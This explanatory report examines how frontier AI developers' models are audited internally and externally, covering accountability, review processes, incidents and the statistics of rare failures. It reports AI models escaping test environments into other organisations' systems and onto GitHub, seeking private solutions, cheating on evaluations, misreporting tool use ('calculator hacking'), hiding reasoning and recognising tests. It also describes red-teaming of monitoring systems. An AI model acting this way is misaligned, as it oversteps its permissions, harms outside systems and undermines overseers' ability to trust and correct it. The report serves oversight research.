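# Internal and external audits of frontier AI developers: what they can catch, what they miss and how their results can be made public

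## What an audit of an AI developer is, and what accountability requires

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In an audit of a developer, someone independent of the people who did the work checks it against a stated claim or standard and reports a judgement. The claim might be that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, or that an intruder could not copy the model from the company's servers. Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit gives in the claim.

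Most checking of these models is still internal review by the developer's own staff, committees and board. Developers also use external evaluators, which are outside bodies that test models or examine a company's practices. OpenAI did so before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and the field has grown since. The US government endorsed external evaluation on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord has four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board that hears from all of them. The accord has no legal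 force, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formalized industry self-regulation. By early December the companies had agreed to hire their external auditors before the end of the month, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, but it is much less clear what those auditors will do.

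### Between training and release

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does with an input. A developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and, increasingly, to act as an agent that carries out long tasks by running code, browsing or sending messages. Near the end of this work, the developer has to decide whether it can safely release the model.

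That decision usually has two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on what its member companies do. Staff first test whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If it does, they add safeguards, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests, and then test whether the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

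Release is not a clear boundary, because a company's own engineers may use a model long before any customer does (internal deployment), and the company keeps changing the model and the software around it afterwards. Testing can also do damage. Mascellino mentions four cases, which Anthropic disclosed, in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. An auditor who examined only the finished product would have had no reason to examine those tests.

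What harms should an auditor look for? Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort them into four groups:

- Misuse: someone deliberately uses a model for a cyberattack, a biological weapon, fraud and so on.
- Unintended behaviour: an agent does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files. At the far end lies loss of control, where people can no longer monitor or correct a system, or where the system resists their attempts.
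- Failures of information security, above all theft of the weights. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
- Harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. Brundage and colleagues call these "emergent social phenomena".

When tested on the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, the list covered every case except those that involved no frontier AI and those that caused little harm. This is a reasonable check for everyday harms but a weak one for catastrophes, because the database includes only incidents that have already happened and become known. A comparison with the developers' own safety policies is more informative. The policies fully covered only information security and partly covered each of the other groups on the list. A developer can therefore pass an audit against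 its own policy without the audit examining a harm that the policy leaves out.

### Four kinds of check

People use "audit" for at least four activities, which need different evidence and support different conclusions.

Testing a model means giving it tasks and scoring what it does. The score measures only how that version of the model performed on those tasks, which is usually less than people want to know. For example, cybersecurity tests often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a reviewer has to ask whether success in these exercises reflects real offensive skill or only skill at solving puzzles. Similarly, a high score on a biology test may reflect general knowledge of microbiology and be only weak evidence that the model knows how to make a weapon.

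A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how large a given risk from its models is. Reviewing one is closer to refereeing a paper. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion and looks for unstated assumptions, and can do this without using the model. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models in this way. The Forum concedes that a review of test methods on paper cannot catch errors in how the tests were run, which tend to surface only when an outsider repeats the tests. A review of the whole argument must have the same limit, because the reasoning can be sound even when a number in it is wrong.

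An audit of a developer's practices examines the company itself. It checks, for example, who can access the model weights, whether anyone monitors what AI agents do on the company's own network, and whether the people who approved a release followed company policy. METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* describes an audit of this kind, in which METR attacked the systems meant to detect misbehaviour in order to find their weak points. A model's good behaviour is not evidence that such systems work.

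An incident investigation starts from something that went wrong and works backwards. The investigator tries to find out what happened, why, and whether it could happen again, using whatever logs and memories survive. The findings can describe one episode in great detail without showing how often such episodes occur.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* has separate entries for its own risk assessment exercises, its reviews of developers' assessments and its evaluations of models. Press coverage and company announcements rarely distinguish between these activities.

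### Who has audited what

METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and people began to describe it as an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), METR denied that it had audited anyone and called the work "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or research collaborations. It explained that it had worked under nondisclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally expected the findings to affect the decision to release the models. METR had also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. In OpenAI's case, the testers never had the final version of the model and could not train it further to see what it might become capable of.

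Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety ...", together with evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification here means confirming that a specific claim is true, and evaluation means measuring or analysing a system or an organisation. An auditor who only verified claims would let the developer choose what gets checked, because the developer chooses what to claim. Evaluation against a standard also covers matters the developer has made no claims about.

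The definition also covers the whole company. The concern is an "abstraction error", in which someone examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the overall risk. For example, a model's refusal of every dangerous request in a test gives little assurance if an employee can steal the weights.

By this standard, they wrote, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Yet they also count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels. These statements seem inconsistent, but they probably mean that the lowest level is a first step that falls short of full frontier AI auditing. Three of the paper's many co-authors worked at METR and several others at organisations that assess AI, so the paper is partly an account of what people in a young profession would like it to become. In September 2026,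 Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit.

### From claim to consequence

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives no meaningful help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. Outside biologists repeat some of the company's tests and design others of their own. They conclude that the model gives no meaningful help to novices but does to people with laboratory training. They report this to the board and publish a shorter version. The company then delays the release until it has better safeguards.

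Every audit, whether of a model, a company or a set of accounts, involves a claim or standard, evidence, a judgement, a report and a consequence. Any one of these can fail even when the others are sound.

- The claim can be so vague that no finding would count against it.
- The evidence can come from the wrong version of the model, or from a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.
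- The judgement can soften because the evaluator depends on the company, or has simply come to like the people there.
- The report can lose its main finding to redaction, or readers can take a narrow result for a general endorsement.
- The consequence can fail to arrive because nobody has both the duty and the power to act.

Under the White House accord's timetable, as Stan reports it, each company hires its auditor by 31 December 2026 but has until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls. For a month, the auditor may have nothing definite to audit against. A company could sensibly ask the auditor to help with the standards during that time, but this would raise a problem similar to one that Desai (2026) describes in *Schellman CEO*, which argues that a firm that helped to design the controls should not certify them. Desai also objects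 that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the complaint still seems right.

### What accountability adds

An audit can be done correctly at every step up to the report and still leave the public no better off. A stricter definition of accountability helps explain why, since in everyday use the word means little more than good behaviour. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a paper about the institutions of the European Union, Mark Bovens (2007) complained that the term had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor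 and a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, a journalist or a superior. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars have disagreed about that last element. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because this distinguishes being held to account from providing information without risk of consequences. Bad publicity or a ruined career can count as a sanction, as can a fine. The forum doesn't have to impose the sanction itself. Ombudsmen and many audit offices, for example, can expose mismanagement and recommend changes, but they leave enforcement to parliaments because they have no power to enforce. An external evaluator with no power over a developer can therefore still help hold it to account,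 provided that someone with power reads the evaluator's findings.

Suppose an evaluator spends a month inside a developer and correctly finds that the company's monitoring misses anything its AI agents do through one particular tool. The evaluator tells the board, the company closes the gap within a week, and nobody outside ever sees the report. The audit was useful, but the company has accounted only to its board, which could question the managers and dismiss them. A legislator or a customer cannot ask how long the gap had been open or judge whether the repair was adequate. Nobody outside could even tell whether the company had closed the gap or had read the report and done nothing.

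Public accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to outsiders who can question it, judge it and impose consequences, so it requires a report that outsiders can read. Publishing the report is not enough. Bovens argues that transparency gives outsiders information but does not guarantee that any of them will examine it. A developer that posts hundreds of pages about a new model but answers no questions has been transparent without being accountable.

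It is harder to say whether a voluntary scheme can meet the definition. Bovens allows that an actor may impose the obligation on itself, such as through voluntary audits, but insists that it must feel obliged to come forward and must not be free to give whatever account it likes. Trump called the accord morally binding. The test will be whether a company would suffer for hiring an undemanding auditor or ignoring a demanding one, and the commitments that Stan lists give outsiders little basis for judgment. They include no commitment to publish the auditor's findings and no deadline for the auditor to finish. The forum they provide for is an independent committee of the company's own board, which each company will "aim" to convene by the end of January.

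## How developers review their own models, and why careful review still misses risks

Most of what a developer's board learns about a new model comes from the company's own staff, who have the weights and training records and know how earlier versions behaved. Even so, several of the best-documented cases of missed risks happened at companies that had completed their planned reviews.

### From the first tests to monitoring

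OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT in spring 2025. Staff ran "offline evaluations", fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced employees also talked to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do and the model's answers on subjects like suicide and health. For frontier models, staff also checked for severe risks such as bioweapons, and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) tried to make the model misbehave. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those to the existing version.

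The main safety evaluations could stop a launch, but OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (inventing facts) more to track progress than to block a release.

For the most serious risks, developers set capability thresholds in advance in a written safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly cause a catastrophe through sabotage. The fourth covers automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

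A developer that sets its own risk thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic says its models may give threat actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording is arguably more precise, but a reviewer who checked only whether a model met the current threshold would not notice that the threshold had changed.

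The results then go into a risk report, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months. The system card released with each new model mainly covers what the model can do. A risk report also examines the company's security and safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Sign-off arrangements vary. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the board to overrule senior management on certain decisions, while Anthropic's policy required the board to approve changes to the policy itself. After a developer approves a model, staff and automated systems monitor how it behaves in use and can restrict or withdraw it. Anthropic also plans to monitor its own laboratories by logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

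### The three lines

Banks and most listed companies divide risk management among three groups, an arrangement auditors call the Three Lines Model. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should do the same. The first line makes the product and is responsible for its risks. At an AI developer, it consists of the teams that train and ship models. The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance and security, who help and challenge those teams. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the core work and reports directly to the board.

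One reason for a third line, internal audit, is that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report, for instance by pointing out flaws in its method.

Judging by public information, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function when Schuett wrote. Schuett thinks internal auditors could examine how a company decides which tests to run, and could challenge staff who explain away a worrying result. They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. The framework may require a pause when safeguards are inadequate, and a pause is so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Internal auditors could also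 receive complaints from employees who fear retaliation, such as an engineer whose research lead threatens to fire them for raising concerns about a model.

Schuett concedes that internal audit would slow some releases, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence it, and that few people know both auditing and AI. The shortage of such people may be the most serious problem, because an auditor who can't follow a technical argument has to ask the first line to explain it, and so loses much of the independence that the reporting line was meant to provide.

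Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that audits of a model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities but go out of date fastest, because models change and attackers find new ways around the safeguards. The results of auditing the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay current longer, and those of governance audits stay current longest. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual model audit would miss most of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets them decide who does the assessment.

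Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team already does part of this job. It tries to demonstrate ways in which the company's safety methods could fail, and Anthropic asked it to review a pilot risk report alongside METR (Anthropic, 2025). This technical criticism is valuable, but internal audit in Schuett's sense would also need to report directly to the board and cover the whole company.

### A hazard without a test

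On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

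The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. The A/B result should have reassured OpenAI only a little, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so sycophancy can improve a model's score. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not call the problem sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model.

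The company gave more weight to good test results than to the vague unease of a few experienced people. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed its system prompt that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call". The company had a rule against the behaviour and had discussed the risk, and its testers had partly noticed the problem, but it had no test for it that could stop the launch. An internal auditor who knew little about machine learning could probably have found this gap by comparing the rules for model behaviour with the list of launch tests.

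OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, which will help with sycophancy but not with hazards nobody has thought to test for. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. The second change is more useful because it gives weight to a tester's concern about a problem nobody has defined yet. It will also be harder to keep to, since managers can easily dismiss a vague worry when a launch is due.

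### A new kind of model

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model then behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The task's public instructions said to submit results on GitHub, and the model got out of its restricted environment to submit them there. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself.

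The new element was the model's persistence. A short test gives a model few chances to keep trying after being refused, and many of the safety controls judged actions one at a time. Over hours or days, a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole task and can interrupt it. Staff then recreated a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited internal access, and by late July it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks.

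This is encouraging but fairly narrow evidence. The situations came from failures that OpenAI already knew about, and the next model may fail in some other way. The company also gave no counts, and its own staff judged the severity of what the safeguards had missed.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should combine tests with limited, closely monitored use and be ready to pause. That seems right, but it makes internal use part of the testing, and the effects may not stay inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. This did no obvious harm, because the method was a better way to train a small language model, but the company could not have taken back something dangerous either.

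### Work before release

A review timed to the public launch would have come too late for that model, which was already causing problems in internal use. Gomez and colleagues found that external assurance also largely left out risks from internal use before release.

Developers can also need to supervise their tests, as Anthropic learned when its Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. A letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, states that by Anthropic's account the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a critic's reading, but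 the dates support it. Anthropic already had the transcripts, but apparently nobody checked them for this kind of failure until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review.

Safeguards can have gaps of the same kind. The Next Web reported that 133 million chats with Anthropic's contractors ran without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Finding this gap required checking where the filters were switched on, because testing how well they recognise dangerous requests could not have revealed it.

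Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. Regular reports help with timing because they fall due whether or not the company is about to launch anything, but they also lag behind events. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that now seemed long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

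Outsiders who tried to defeat the internal monitoring at Anthropic, and later at OpenAI, found gaps at both companies within weeks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) recommends that outsiders periodically assess the risks from internal use at every developer. METR had just piloted such an assessment with several companies, and warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

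### Shared assumptions

Internal reviewers usually share the company's beliefs and deadlines. Schuett worries that people who evaluate a model they built may play down a bad result, perhaps without realising it, because they want to release the model. But reviewers with no wish to play anything down can still be wrong if they all have the same mistaken picture of what the company did. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains a good example.

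The pilot report concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. This conclusion relied heavily on the model's weaknesses. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks and could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them.

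METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Some concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to keep the intentions but not write them down. A chain of thought that shows no bad intentions is then much weaker evidence that the model has none. Anthropic first replied that its training had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside Anthropic, which had the relevant facts all along.

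METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the argument was weakest on hidden reasoning, because Anthropic had shown at most that Opus 4 could not conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. The model might still be able to recognise a test, or keep quiet about a bad motive, without any written reasoning, since these tasks may be simple enough. METR considered this unlikely to create much risk in Opus 4, partly because the model was not very capable, but that reason becomes weaker as models improve.

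In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk, now from Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. This time, however, METR was uncertain about one of the four general claims behind that conclusion, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals (goals its developer did not intend) from Anthropic's tests. Many of those tests used artificial scenarios, which the model might have recognised. They had also missed some misbehaviour that was found elsewhere, although none of it was severe. When METR measured the models' abilities, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did, though it had not checked the two models in identical ways.

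Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether, within three months and with better tools around it, the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. It reported that none thought so, but three had originally said it was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR could not tell whether the follow-up had cleared up a misunderstanding of the question or pressured people to give the convenient answer. Even without the follow-up, a survey of 16 of the developer's own employees is a weak way to rule out a dangerous capability.

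Surveys like this matter more as other evidence runs out. By August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered improvements. The company said Claude was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Because the threshold is tied to a doubling of progress, deciding whether it has been reached now depends heavily on how well staff can judge their own acceleration.

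METR was more critical of the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which also relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. After Anthropic made changes, METR no longer objected to how the company presented the evidence but still found the evidence itself too weak (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

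On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The March review had relied on similar evidence, namely weeks of public use without a major incident. Nobody has such evidence when deciding whether to release a model, so METR's agreement reflects how the release turned out more than whether Anthropic had good enough grounds for it at the time.

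These reviews also depended on Anthropic's honesty. METR said that in the pilot it had to take many of the company's claims on good faith, and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. To check the company's answers to its list of assumptions, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. METR found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. In the March review, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it did not.

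### What insiders know

Developers argue that nobody else understands their systems as well as they do. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but cannot replace them, because internal teams have deep knowledge of their models and how they made them. It says outsiders bring specialised expertise, different methods and a fresh perspective.

Much of the record supports the view that developers are well placed to review their own models. OpenAI's own testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, and its own monitoring caught a long-running model misbehaving. METR based its reviews on documents and answers from Anthropic, some of which it could not directly verify, such as estimates of how much more computing power had gone into one model than another. Without that material, an outside reviewer would have taken far longer and learned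 less.

But in most of these failures, the developer already had the information it needed. OpenAI knew its testers were uneasy and launched anyway. Anthropic had the transcripts of its tests for three months, and it had the facts about its training when it gave METR the wrong answer. An outsider can help by asking questions the builders have stopped asking and insisting on an answer, even without knowing the system better than they do.

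At present the developer largely decides whether anyone gets to question its review of its own models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls the company's risk reports a gain in transparency but says they still rely largely on self-reporting. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect and remove some of the company's directors, the power to request an external review of any risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust did not request a review of the August report.

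## What a clean test result can and cannot show

Suppose a developer sends a new model 10,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses all of them. A model that complied with one such request in 5,000 would still have about a one-in-seven chance of passing this test. The clean result is good evidence that the model does not fail often, but it does not rule out rare failures, which add up quickly when millions of people use the model.

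### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails on a single use. If the tests are independent of one another and resemble real use, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, statisticians find the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

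After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.0003, which would mean 30,000 failures a day at 100 million uses a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show this. To lower this upper limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tests.

The calculation also assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of them, the bound rises modestly to 3/(0.8n), or 37,500 failures a day in this example. The assumption that the tests resemble real use is usually the first to fail, and it can cause a much larger error.

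### When tests do not resemble real use

Slightly rewording a harmful request can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the chance rose to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

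The result also depends on how many times each request is made. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took one answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A test with one try per request is therefore weak evidence about what a user who keeps trying could get. Even 10,000 clean answers to a single request put an upper limit on the failure rate for that request only.

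The obvious remedy is to test models on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then count various kinds of misbehaviour. Where the frequency of a behaviour later changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in 7 of the 13.

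Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's on only 11 of 20 behaviours, and on average it was no better. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, even though the tests used real users' messages.

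Outside evaluators rarely have private conversations to replay. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But for six behaviours connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. WildChat contains little agentic work, so it is least useful for testing agentic systems, which are now auditors' main concern.

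### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test set can contain information about rare failures even if none occur, because some requests come closer to causing a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict what would happen at a larger scale. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

Researchers can use a sample of only 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the worst request in, say, 100,000 is to produce an unwanted behaviour. For each sampled request, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour, then convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points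 should often lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend that line to get the forecast.

To check the method, they generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used small samples to predict the worst request in much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that extrapolated from average requests gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

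These are good results for a hard problem, but some forecasts were far off. The average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that figure and the 72% describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of over 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error of this size made little practical difference. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes far more sampling.

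Jones and colleagues tested their method only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample. They drew the sample and the deployment queries from the same source, and they did not study attackers who adapt to the model's refusals. The method therefore accounts for the larger size of a deployment but assumes that its queries resemble those in the sample.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later applied the forecast to real WildChat messages marked as toxic, to predict the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One explanation is that the sample may lack a rare kind of request. In one of the paper's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of all requests, so a sample of 44 requests usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 requests usually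 contained at least one. If a model's behaviour on ordinary requests carries little information about its behaviour on the rare kind, no analysis of the ordinary requests will produce a good forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures fall on the line. In their experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst failures much less likely. They used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well this would work on a frontier model. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by causing the same harm later in its reply. An auditor of a model trained this way should use some measurements that the developer did not train on.

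Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities of harmful answers using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They alter the model's internal activations to make it more willing to give harmful answers, sample from this altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an evaluator with only black-box access cannot use it. By combining the estimates with extreme value theory, they also predicted the worst case on held-out requests. This was a fairly easy test because they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the held-out set and the set used to make the prediction.

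### Why a second review adds less than expected

Suppose a developer has two teams review the same model, and each misses 20% of the problems. If their errors are independent, both teams miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the problems. If they always miss the same problems, the second review adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. In general, two reviewers with the same miss rate m, whose errors have correlation r, both miss a fraction m² + r × m(1 − m) of the problems. With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 12%, three times the figure for independent errors.

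The error grows when a developer stacks many safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If one weakness defeats all ten, they fail together 10% of the time.

AI reviewers' errors are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged about 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with an average error correlation of r are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges, so these nine were equivalent to 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent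 to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

Using better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar problem in code. AI agents using 23 different models wrote 48 versions of one program, and many of the versions shared failures.

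This is awkward for developers who use their own models as graders. Sheahan and Carroll, for example, used an OpenAI model to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors', and acknowledged that the grader might favour related models. They got almost the same ranking with a second grader, but it was also an OpenAI model.

Reviewers can look for contradictions instead of relying on agreement. A model that affirms both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them, so contradictions reveal some errors even when nobody knows the right answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses this idea to calculate a minimum for shared error. The method cannot give a maximum, because it doesn't detect false beliefs that models share and hold consistently.

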